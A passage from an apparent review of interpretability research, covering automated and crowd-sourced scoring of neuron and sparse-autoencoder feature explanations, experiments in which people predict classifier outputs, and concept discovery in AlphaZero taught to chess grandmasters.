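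In the dog-fur trial, suppose the spaniel has an average similarity of 0.6 to the shaggy dogs and 0.2 to the metal objects, and the saucepan has 0.25 and 0.45. Then d₁ is 0.4, d₂ is −0.2 and the difference is 0.6. If α were 5, p would be 95%. The average of p over 20 such trials is the unit's machine interpretability score.

The program compares pictures without producing a description of what the unit detects. It can also succeed by elimination, the shortcut that *Capability ≠ Interpretability* criticised in the human task. For example, 0.25 of the 0.6 difference comes from the saucepan looking more like the metal objects than the spaniel does. The other 0.35 comes from the spaniel looking more like the dogs than the saucepan does.

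The score predicts people's accuracy very well. Across the conditions of the 2023 experiment, its correlation with people's average accuracy was 0.98. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimated was possible given the noise in the human data. Only about 30 people judged each unit, so if people would choose correctly 80% of the time in the long run, the recorded figure could easily be 73% or 87%.

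They also tested the score on units that nobody had judged. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and tested 236 crowd workers on them. People did better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the low-scoring units. The score thus gave a way to predict which units people will find easy, which the 2023 study had looked for without success.

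Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which they estimate would have cost over $1 billion with human participants. GoogLeNet had the highest average score, so the early experiments may have used an unusually easy model. However, the averages only ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. Models that were better at classifying images tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Some models had a distinct group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5.

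The researchers also followed a ResNet-50 through its training. The score was well above chance before training began, rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data and then slowly fell. An untrained network has random weights, so a high score doesn't mean a unit has learned anything useful. The images that activate it most might just share a colour. The score would be an easy way to choose units for beginners in the guessing game, but it wouldn't show which units are worth learning.

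*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler rule in an earlier attempt. Its program chose the query image most similar to any one of the nine high-activation images and ignored the low-activation ones. It measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how a small image network responds to two images. The program's choices matched people's with a score of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it did this well only for early layers of ResNet-50, where units tend to respond to simple patterns.

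That 0.71 isn't directly comparable with the later correlation of 0.80, because Klindt and colleagues tried to predict individual answers, which is harder than predicting the average accuracy of 30 people. Their program, like people, was less accurate when the query images were less extreme.

### Yes-or-no tests for explanations

With language models, simulation took the most compute, and sparse autoencoders made the problem worse because they can have millions of features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed testing whether an explanation can separate text that activates a feature from text that doesn't.

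The two main methods are detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and several short texts, and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 study that used fuzzing, notes that the method replaces predicting continuous values with answering a yes-or-no question.

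For example, a feature might activate on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". In detection, the model should answer yes when given "please don't stop the music". In fuzzing, it should accept a version of that sentence with "stop" marked and reject one with "music" marked.

Ignoring the size of the activation loses less than one might expect. For a feature that is rarely active, let m be its average activation when it is active, and s the standard deviation of those activations. Someone who always knew whether the feature was active, and guessed m whenever it was, would account for about this share of the variation:

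m² / (m² + s²)

If s is half of m, the share is 80%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.89. If s equals m, the share is 50% and the correlation is 0.71. A player of the guessing game could therefore get a good score on many features just by learning when they activate.

EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, published the costs of these scoring methods in July 2024. To score five texts, simulation needed a prompt of about 24,000 tokens, while detection or fuzzing needed fewer than 800. A simulator has to produce a value for every token and needs long worked examples to learn the format. Detection and fuzzing ask for yes-or-no answers, which take few tokens and which smaller models can give reliably. At the prices of the time, scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini cost $4,700 by simulation and $125 by detection or fuzzing. Testing each feature on 70 texts instead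 of five would cost about 14 times as much.

The 70-text version of detection used 50 texts that activated the feature, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 20 random texts that didn't. A model that always answered yes would be right on 71% of them. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on activating and non-activating texts. Always answering yes gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

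The scores that take less compute correlate only moderately with simulation scores (0.61), but they have become common. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 75% for detection and 76% for fuzzing, and concludes that most of its explanations are faithful. That conclusion seems generous, because if guessing gives 50%, the earlier correction for lucky guesses puts the share of known answers at only about half.

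### What the cheaper tests miss

An explanation can pass detection even if it is much too broad. For example, "the word 'stop'" is wrong for the feature above, which ignores most uses of "stop". Like the cutlery player's mistake, this one is easy to miss, because 20 random texts will probably not contain the word. EleutherAI acknowledged the problem and tried using texts that activate similar features as near misses, but that method didn't properly handle features that often activate together.

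In fuzzing, the scoring model did reasonably well when the right tokens were marked, but EleutherAI found that it "utterly fails" to recognise wrong marks, even though these were on random tokens. The researchers suspected that the task was too hard for the model.

They also asked a model to write ten sentences that should activate a feature, using only the explanation. For a significant fraction of explanations, the sentences didn't activate the feature. The model may have written poor sentences, or the explanation may have left out something essential about the context.

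Explanations also depend on the examples used to write them. Those based only on the most-activating texts tend to be specific and to fail on weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues found that sampling from the whole range of activations covers more cases but can make the explanation too vague. OpenAI had found that adding weaker activations lowered its scores, while EleutherAI found that sampling more widely raised scores for GPT-2 features. Much of this difference probably comes from the tests, since EleutherAI's included as many weak activations as strong ones and OpenAI's often concentrated on the strongest.

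Some features have no good explanation in terms of the input. One feature in Pythia, a small language model, activates on assorted function words and punctuation marks, and makes sense only in light of the words it promotes, such as "she" and "her". Paulo and colleagues describe another feature, in Gemma 2 9B, that makes the model produce words about reputation and gets a detection score of only 0.6. They propose testing explanations of a feature's effect on output by changing its activation and checking whether the resulting text makes the explanation easier to guess. A player of the guessing game would struggle with these features, as the detection model does, because both see only inputs.

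EleutherAI directly compared a person with the models as explainers once. One of the researchers explained 35 features of GPT-2, and the models explained 350. The team concluded that the explanations were similar, and noted that people don't always write the kind of explanation that scores well. The comparison is too little evidence to rank people against models, because it involved only one person and he had helped design the tests. He also wrote explanations and didn't predict activations.

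### Crowd workers judge the explanations

When people rate explanations of image units, they usually see the most-activating images and say how well the explanation fits them. This doesn't test whether the explanation also fits thousands of images that leave the unit inactive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead gave crowd workers an explanation and 15 images, and asked them to select the images that contained the concept. The explanation's score was the correlation between these answers and the unit's activations.

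Each worker in effect simulated the unit, but could only predict "on" or "off". Workers didn't know they were predicting a unit and never learned its true activation, so they had no chance to improve. Still, the task is close to the human simulation missing from OpenAI's study.

Scoring an explanation on every image is very expensive. Each answer cost $0.004, so getting three answers for each of 50,000 images would cost $600 per explanation. A random sample would be cheaper but often useless. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a mountain goat, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them.

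The researchers therefore sampled some images more often than others. They used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a piece of text, to guess which images contained the concept. An image was more likely to be sampled if both the unit's activation and SigLIP's estimate were far from their averages. To avoid biasing the result, they weighted each image in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an image with ten times the usual chance counted a tenth as much. This method reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

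The other saving came from handling mistakes better. Crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of images and two out of three workers say that it is present. A majority vote would count it as present, but the actual probability is

(0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05) / (0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05 + 0.23² × 0.77 × 0.95) ≈ 15%

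If all three say yes, the probability is 66%. The researchers used these probabilities in place of votes, and could replace the 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each image. If SigLIP gave an image a 50% chance of containing the concept, two yes answers out of three would raise it to 77%. This cut the number of answers needed by a factor of about three.

Together the two methods cut the cost of evaluating 1,000 explanations about 40-fold, from about $90,000 to $2,160. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), had claimed a 150-fold saving and estimated that workers were wrong only 13% of the time. Even with both methods, the 2026 researchers expected their estimated correlations to be off by about 20% on average.

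### Which explanations did best

The study compared five methods on 100 units from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Linear Explanations did best, with average correlations of 0.18 for ResNet-50 and 0.25 for the transformer. It normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but in this test it could use only one concept. The researchers think it did best because it is designed to fit the whole range of activations, while several of the other methods focus on the highest ones.

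Those averages make its lead look more secure than it is. The winning version of Linear Explanations learned from SigLIP's labels, and the researchers also used SigLIP to help choose the images and interpret the workers' answers. When they left SigLIP out of the interpretation, the averages fell to 0.13 and 0.10. Linear Explanations still came first, but its advantage over CLIP-Dissect, an older and simpler method, was no longer statistically significant for either model, according to the study's supplement.

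A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a unit's activations. Some of the shortfall comes from units that no single concept could cover, such as a ResNet-50 unit that responded to both trains and invertebrates. Several units in the transformer had explanations that scored above 0.5, including one unit that seemed to activate only on mountain goats.

Some of it also comes from the workers. Their agreement with one another was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When labelling images for a smaller set of units, three of the researchers reached 0.77, while crowd workers reached 0.40. Careful players could therefore probably do better than the crowd, even before practice.

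In an automated test with SigLIP in place of the workers, allowing more concepts raised Linear Explanations' score on ResNet-50 from 0.24 with one concept to 0.38 with an average of about five. The longer explanations are harder for people to use, because predicting an activation means judging every concept and adding up the weights.

### Agents and trained describers

An agent can investigate a unit much as Nanda recommends, by forming a hypothesis and trying to disprove it. MAIA, one of the methods in the crowd study, is a language model with tools for viewing images that strongly activate the unit, editing them and generating new ones. It should have an advantage over methods that use only a fixed set of examples.

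In practice, it finished last on ResNet-50 and third on the transformer when SigLIP helped interpret the answers. Oikarinen and colleagues found that it sometimes produced the best explanation, such as "vibrant green elements in nature" for one ResNet-50 unit. For other units its explanations were too specific or missed the concept, and sometimes it returned only "Undetermined Selectivity". On the first attempt it gave no description for about 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 units and 20 of the 100 transformer units.

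MAIA was also slow and expensive. Explaining 100 units cost $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for the transformer, and covering the whole ResNet-50 layer would have taken about 255 hours. Linear Explanations took about an hour for that layer, and CLIP-Dissect about five minutes. MAIA used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what an agent built on a current model could do. The researchers also think methods like MAIA might do better on dictionary features, which the study didn't include.

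*Automating interpretability with agents*, a LessWrong post, uses agents to explain features in language models. Its baseline is explanations from Delphi, a pipeline with detection and fuzzing scores. Its standard for a correct explanation is stricter than a high score. The explanation must cover most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two short sentences and withstand attempts to disprove it.

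Another approach is to train a model to read activations directly. In *Neurons to Words* (2025), Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They replaced each of the 1,568 activations from its first layer with one of five letters, which stood for levels from "zero" to "very high", and fine-tuned two language models to turn the letters into a description. The correct description for one image was "3 shapes: 1 corner, 1 horizontal, 1 diagonal". The training data were 15,000 synthetic images labelled automatically and 100 real digits that the researchers labelled by hand.

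This method describes the image that produced the activations. It doesn't explain what any one unit does, so its output wouldn't help anyone predict how that unit would respond to a new image. The researchers also had to inspect the layer themselves to decide which shapes the descriptions should mention. For a layer whose features nobody recognises, they would have no correct answers to train on.

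### People and machines compared

The methods answer different questions, so their results can't form a single ranking.

| Who or what predicts | What they predict | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 2023 | which of two images activates a unit more | about 80% correct with photographs | about $16 per unit |
| Image-similarity program | how accurate people are on a unit | correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy | no participants to pay |
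| GPT-4, using its own explanations | the activation on every token | average correlation of 0.15 | about $0.24 per score on Neuronpedia |
| Language model, detection or fuzzing | whether a text or marked token activates a feature | median of 75% or 76% correct | about a hundredth of a cent for five texts |
| Crowd workers, 2026 | whether a described concept is in an image | average correlation of 0.18 or 0.25 for the best method | $2.16 per explanation |

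The accuracy comparison that comes closest to being fair is between SigLIP and the crowd workers, who did the same labelling task. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human answers per unit. Human answers alone were better above about 1,000 per unit, and combining the two was best for numbers in between. The test used ordinary ImageNet categories, which are probably easy for SigLIP, and the workers had no training on the units.

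None of these studies compares a practised person with a model on the same unit and the same inputs. The image-similarity program doesn't provide this comparison, because it is calibrated to human results and predicts people's accuracy, not the unit's activation. A fair test would give a player and a language model the same 200 inputs with their true activations, then ask both to predict the activations for new inputs.

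Machines can cover far more units at a much lower cost. The 2026 crowd workers earned roughly $12 an hour. At that wage, 200 guesses at five seconds each would cost about $3.30, so a million features would cost about $3.3 million even if 200 guesses per feature were always enough. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their system could explain a million features for $200. The guessing game therefore makes sense only for a small number of units of particular interest.

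People may have an advantage with units that are hard to describe. *AutoPsych*, a proposal for automating image experiments, points out that scoring with language models works only for concepts that can be put into words. Players and the image-similarity program don't have that limit, but the program can't predict how strongly a unit will respond to a given picture.

Anyone can copy a written explanation, test it on new inputs and find out where it fails, but they can check a player's skill only by giving that player more inputs. If players wrote down what they had learned, the gap between their accuracy and that of someone using only the text would show how much of the skill they had failed to put into words.

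## Experiments in which people predict a whole model's outputs

Several studies have briefly trained people to predict what a whole model will do, for example whether a classifier will label a film review positive or negative. Participants study some of the model's answers and then predict its answers to new inputs. The skill is similar to the one in the guessing game, but participants usually choose between two labels instead of giving a number. Most of the researchers were more interested in whether explanations help people than in the effects of practice.

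Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One classifier classified film reviews by whether they were positive, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested about 240 crowd workers on each of three image classifiers, which distinguished huskies from wolves, two families of leaves, and two species of fox. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 crowd workers predicted whether a classifier would label hotel reviews genuine or fake. Some worked with a version of BERT and others with a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word.

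| Experiment | Training | Test | Accuracy without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal, forward test | 16 examples with the model's answers | 16 or 32 new inputs | 70% |
| Hase and Bansal, counterfactual test | the model's answer to each original input | an edited version of the same input | 63% |
| Colin and colleagues | three rounds of five examples | seven new images after each round | 63% for dogs, 79% for leaves and 59% for foxes after the last round |
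| Arora and colleagues | 20 reviews to guess and then edit | ten more reviews | 53% for the linear model, 57% for BERT |

Guessing gives 50% in every row.

### Answering the question without knowing the model

People can do well in these experiments without learning anything about the model. Someone who has to predict whether a classifier will call a review positive can just decide whether the review is positive. Suppose the classifier is right with probability a, the person would be right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then give the same answer with probability

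agreement = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

If a person and a classifier each judge 90% of reviews correctly, and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of reviews, even if the person has never seen any of the classifier's answers. Agreement would probably be higher in practice, because a review that confuses a person may well confuse the classifier too.

Hase and Bansal dealt with this by choosing test inputs so that each classifier was right on half of them. With a = 0.5, the formula gives 50% for any value of p, so film critics would have no advantage. But the test then contains far more of each classifier's mistakes than people would normally see, since the two classifiers were right on 81% and 83% of ordinary inputs.

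Colin and colleagues used the same half-and-half mixture for the dogs and the foxes. They didn't balance the leaves, because they didn't expect crowd workers to know any botany. This may partly explain why people did best on the leaves.

Arora and colleagues chose fake hotel reviews partly because people are bad at spotting them, with an accuracy of about 60%. Even this limited ability can account for the participants' scores. BERT was right on 90% of the reviews, so someone who ignored it and judged the reviews with 60% accuracy would agree with it about 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, close to the 57% scored by participants who had no explanations.

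The problem is smaller for most units inside a network, because their activations aren't answers to questions that people already know how to answer. It remains for linear probes and for units in the output layer, such as the "peacock" unit in the study by Fel and colleagues. For these, the game would need a separate score for cases where the unit or probe is wrong.

### How much people learned from examples alone

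Colin and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest measurement of the effect of practice. People who never saw an explanation took a test after 5, 10 and 15 examples, so their scores show the effect of seeing more of the model's answers. The other groups saw the same kinds of examples with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the classifier. The table includes the best kind of heatmap for the dogs (Grad-CAM) and one of the two best for the leaves (Saliency).

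| Examples studied | Dogs, no explanation | Dogs, with Grad-CAM | Leaves, no explanation | Leaves, with Saliency | Foxes, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 78% | 70% | 83% | 59% |
| 10 | 66% | 86% | 77% | 89% | 62% |
| 15 | 63% | 84% | 79% | 82% | 59% |

Without explanations, people improved by 7 percentage points on the dogs and 8.5 on the leaves, and didn't improve on the foxes. About 30 people each judged seven images per test, or about 210 answers, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. The gain for the leaves is about twice that, and the gain for the dogs could easily be chance. The images in the later tests may also have been easier.

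Fifteen examples is very little practice. Students in the category-learning experiments needed an average of 44 trials to master a rule about one feature of a simple shape, and here people had to find the relevant feature in a photograph. The husky classifier's rule was simple. The researchers had trained it on biased images, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass. But the participants probably looked at the animals first, and the explanations made it much easier to see that they should look elsewhere. After five examples with Grad-CAM, people predicted the classifier better than others did after 15 examples without it.

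In Hase and Bansal's experiment, everyone first made predictions without explanations, then saw explanations and predicted the same items again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but this design can't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of practice. Colin and colleagues object that people may also improve because they are doing the task for the second time.

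The results suggest that this matters more for the counterfactual test than for the forward test. In the forward test, the average change across the five kinds of explanation was close to zero, so a second attempt can't have helped much unless the explanations made predictions worse. In the counterfactual test, all five groups improved, by about 6 points on average. Some of that improvement could have come from practice, and a group that made both sets of predictions without explanations would have shown how much.

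Of the three experiments, Arora and colleagues' training was the most like the game. People guessed the model's label for a review, immediately saw the right answer, and then had up to three minutes to edit the review and see how the model's confidence changed. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each person saw the model's output for about 225 different texts. They earned 10 cents for each correct guess. The study reports only one accuracy for all 30 guesses, including those from training. An average of 57% could mean that nobody learned anything, or that people started at 50% and steadily improved to 64%. If the researchers kept the individual guesses, they could check whether people improved.

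Forgetting is another reason to be careful about short experiments. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned during the test, when they could no longer see the examples. Colin and colleagues let people refer back to the examples, and Arora and colleagues inserted a test review after every two training reviews. The guessing game could easily keep earlier rounds on the screen, so that we could tell whether a player had failed to find the pattern or had forgotten the evidence for it.

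### When explanations helped

Hase and Bansal tested four kinds of explanation and a combination of all four. Two results were statistically significant. LIME, which approximates the classifier's behaviour around one input with a short list of weighted features, raised people's accuracy on the income data by 11 points. Prototype explanations, which show a similar known case and the features that make it similar, raised their accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. Both figures are uncertain by nearly 9 points in either direction.

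Even these two results call for some caution, because the study made 20 such comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, one in 20 would look significant by chance, on average, if no explanation worked. The Prototype result is also only 3.5 points better than the average improvement in the counterfactual test, where practice may have contributed.

Colin and colleagues found stronger effects. Three of the six kinds of heatmap significantly improved predictions for the dogs, and three did so for the leaves, but only SmoothGrad improved both. None helped with the foxes.

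The researchers suggest that the heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not which properties of those parts matter. A heatmap might highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their width or pointedness affects the classification. The highlighted parts of the two kinds of fox were very similar by an automatic measure. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier experiment in which photographs blurred everywhere except the important patch were no more helpful than whole photographs. But the evidence comes from only three sets of images, which differ in many other ways.

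One control group saw maps that marked whatever stood out in each picture and had nothing to do with the classifier. This group did slightly worse on the dogs than people who saw no explanation, but slightly better on the leaves. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, which seems too strong given the result on the leaves.

In Arora and colleagues' experiment, no kind of explanation significantly improved people's predictions. The highest accuracy was 60.5%, for people who saw each word of a review highlighted according to its weight in a simpler model that imitated BERT. For the linear model, highlighting the words according to their true weights raised accuracy only from 53.1% to 54.5%.

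A linear model can be hard to predict, even though researchers often describe such models as easy to interpret, because a hotel review can contain a hundred words or more, each with its own weight. The unit with twenty weak cues would be easier. Arora and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people could predict a linear model of house values with two features but not one with eight. If the same is true of units, players may do well on units that depend on one or two properties and badly on units that add up many, even if the arithmetic is equally simple.

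### People's opinions of explanations

Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve predictions. For individual explanations of film reviews, accuracy differed by somewhere between −3 and +5 points when the rating was 5 rather than 4. The study therefore found no evidence that ratings were connected with accuracy, though there may be a weak connection.

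A likely reason is that people rated an explanation of an answer they could already see, but then had to predict the answer for a changed input. In one example, the classifier gave a positive label to a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". One explanation for the label was the single word "bittersweet". Someone could reasonably find this convincing, but it didn't cover the edited review, which replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". The label changed to negative, and only seven of 13 predictions were right.

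*Do Models Explain Themselves?* found much the same for explanations that language models write about their own answers. People judged how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and logical it seemed. These judgments had a correlation of about 0.01 with how accurately people could predict the model's outputs from the explanation. Random disagreement between the judges can't account for this, since different people's plausibility judgments correlated at 0.39.

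Players of the guessing game could have the same false confidence, so testing them on new inputs would be a better measure of whether they understand a unit than asking them.

### Changing an answer without being able to predict it

Arora and colleagues also measured how well people could edit a review to make the model less sure of its label. People weren't allowed to change what the review said about the stay. They could replace "My husband and I" with "we", for example, but couldn't add a complaint about the staff.

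One group working with BERT saw a list of 40 words during training, 20 that pointed towards "genuine" and 20 towards "fake". The researchers had found the words by training a linear model to imitate BERT's answers on 13,700 other hotel reviews. The linear model matched BERT's label 88% of the time.

The test showed no explanations. People who had previously seen the word list got BERT to change its label for 32% of the reviews, compared with 12% for the group that had never seen explanations. However, the word-list group predicted BERT's labels with 56% accuracy, no better than the others.

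This makes sense if they had learned a few of the model's associations but not how those associations combine. Someone who knows that a word makes BERT more likely to label a review "fake" can delete the word and expect BERT's confidence in that label to fall. To predict the label, they would also need to know whether the other words outweigh it. Similarly, a player might know several things that raise a unit's activation, and be able to write inputs that activate it more strongly, while still guessing poorly about ordinary text. Letting players edit inputs would reveal partial knowledge that their guesses don't show.

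Highlighting helped people much less once it was removed. During training, people who saw the linear model's true weights changed its label for 37% of reviews, compared with 8% for those who didn't. In the test, when neither group could see the weights, the figures were 16% and 15%. People had done better in training mostly by following the highlights, and they remembered little that they could use on new reviews. A short list of words that applied to every review was easier to carry over to new reviews.

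### Predicting a language model's answers

A chatbot can explain its answers in ordinary language, so people might learn to predict its outputs from its explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, it said yes, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork isn't commonly eaten there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't.

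In the main test, a language model wrote ten new yes-or-no questions related to each explanation. Crowd workers who had passed an exam on the task read the explanation and predicted how the model that gave it would answer, or said they couldn't tell. When they made a prediction, it was right 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% of the time for GPT-4. Asking the model to reason before answering, instead of explaining its answer afterwards, made no clear difference.

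People could have got some of these right by answering the questions themselves, since the models were often correct. The researchers told them to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant, and one check suggests that they did. The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and made it write an explanation for the opposite answer. People's accuracy fell from 83% to 38%, and it should have fallen much less if they had been relying on their own knowledge. The study doesn't give a score for people who predicted the same answers without an explanation, so it is hard to say how much the explanations helped.

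Users of a chatbot more often have to judge whether it will get something right, and they usually base that judgment on its earlier answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 examples of such judgments. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how an unnamed model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

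For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. Their revisions were consistent enough that a version of BERT could predict fairly well which pairs would cause them. But the revisions were sometimes badly wrong. Llama 2, for example, correctly worked out where one player ended up after a series of position changes in a football match, but failed on an almost identical problem.

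Mistakes like this can make a better model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly use the first model only for arithmetic but trust the second with all three. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the first model correctly answers all the questions the user gives it, and the second only two-thirds of them.

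Vafa and colleagues report that this happens with real models when mistakes are serious. They scored eight models on how well people's estimated confidence matched each model's performance. For a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 had the worst score (0.379) and the much weaker Alpaca had the best (0.392). At that threshold, the score almost entirely measures people's doubt about questions the model gets wrong, so people would be a little over 60% confident in either model's wrong answers. The models differ by only one or two percentage points, and that difference comes from BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, not from people's own judgments of these models.

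The effect could still be real. GPT-4 gets more questions right, so a user's first impression of it will usually be good, and this may make the user more confident in its answers to questions it gets wrong. Experience might correct that, but participants saw only one answer before each revision and never became familiar with a particular model. Vafa and colleagues suggest collecting the same kind of data over time to see whether people's expectations improve as they gain experience with language models.

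### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models do the predicting. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* compared GPT-4's inferences with those of crowd workers, using a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.49, and people's agreement with one another was 0.50. On a task in which the model had chosen the better of two replies, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, although people didn't agree much on the second task. The comparison covered only inferences from written explanations, and GPT-4 might be much less like a person at learning from examples.

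*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) also had language models learn from examples. The language model, usually GPT-4o mini, read a description of a text classifier's task. In most versions it also saw some inputs with the classifier's answers before predicting the classifier's answers to new inputs. Some versions added explanations based on concepts, which are combinations of neurons much like dictionary features. The simplest description of a concept listed the five words that activated it most.

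The explanations made no clear difference at first. GPT-4o mini was already good at the classifiers' tasks, such as working out someone's occupation from a short biography, and it seemed to be doing the tasks itself instead of using the explanations. So Poché and colleagues hid the category names, changing "Surgeon" to "Class_0", for example, and the explanations then clearly helped.

This only partly solves the problem. If a simulator learns that "Class_0" goes with a concept described by words such as "surgery" and "hospital", it can infer that the category is probably "surgeon" and go back to answering the question on its own instead of predicting the classifier's answer. The explanation would then raise the simulator's score without giving it any information about the classifier's mistakes. A better test would use inputs on which the classifier is wrong half the time, as Hase and Bansal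 did. Poché and colleagues conclude that the language models didn't understand the classifiers they were predicting.

The main purpose of *ConSim* was to rank methods of finding and describing concepts. The rankings were similar whether GPT-4o mini or either of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 did the predicting, and the same method of finding concepts came first each time. The study included no human predictors, so it doesn't show whether people's predictions would produce the same ranking. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models and people led to similar conclusions, but acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that this would hold for their rankings.

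Running GPT-4o mini on 24,560 combinations of classifier, data and explanation cost about $7, while Colin and colleagues paid about $50 to test one kind of explanation on one set of images. A language model could cheaply rule out bad explanations before people see them. It would be a poor guide to how quickly people learn a unit, because it has every example in its prompt each time it answers, while Hase and Bansal's students had trouble remembering 16 examples.

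## Teaching chess grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero

Four of the world's best chess players studied concepts that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero's neural network, and took a test before and after. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts emerged in the network during training, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to the four players.

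### Finding a concept

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore possible moves and replies, and the program plays the first move of the line it rates best.

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction, a weighted combination of the activations in one layer. They assume that when AlphaZero prefers one line to another, the better line usually has more of something at each step. Let z⁺ₜ be the layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a clearly worse line from the same position. The researchers look for a list of weights v such that

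v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Many lists of weights can satisfy this condition, so they choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most of the weights zero. A list of all zeros also satisfies the condition as written, so a working version needs the left side to be larger by some margin. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality.

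Suppose a layer has only three activations. After one move they are (3, 1, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 2) in the worse one, and after two moves they are (4, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0). If the margin is 1, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). It scores the preferred line 1.5 and the worse line 0.5 after one move, and 2 and 1 after two moves. The concept is whatever the first activation measures.

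With only two comparisons, that could easily be an accident. The real layers had 16,384 activations each, so the researchers added more comparisons, using worse lines that branch off later in the plan.

The result gives one number for each position, so it is a unit in the same sense as a dictionary feature, but the researchers chose this one because it separates good plans from bad ones.

### Keeping the concepts that are teachable and new

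Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late. They started from positions in its own games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker one.

Most of the directions the researchers found were useless or already familiar, and two filters removed these. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each concept, the researchers collected positions in which the same weights v satisfied the inequality at every step of AlphaZero's preferred line. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it on some of the positions to match the final version's move probabilities, then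 tested it on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less, which shows that the selected positions were good teaching material. However, students who trained on a concept also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was probably general chess skill.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed the network positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from either set of directions:

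novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both.

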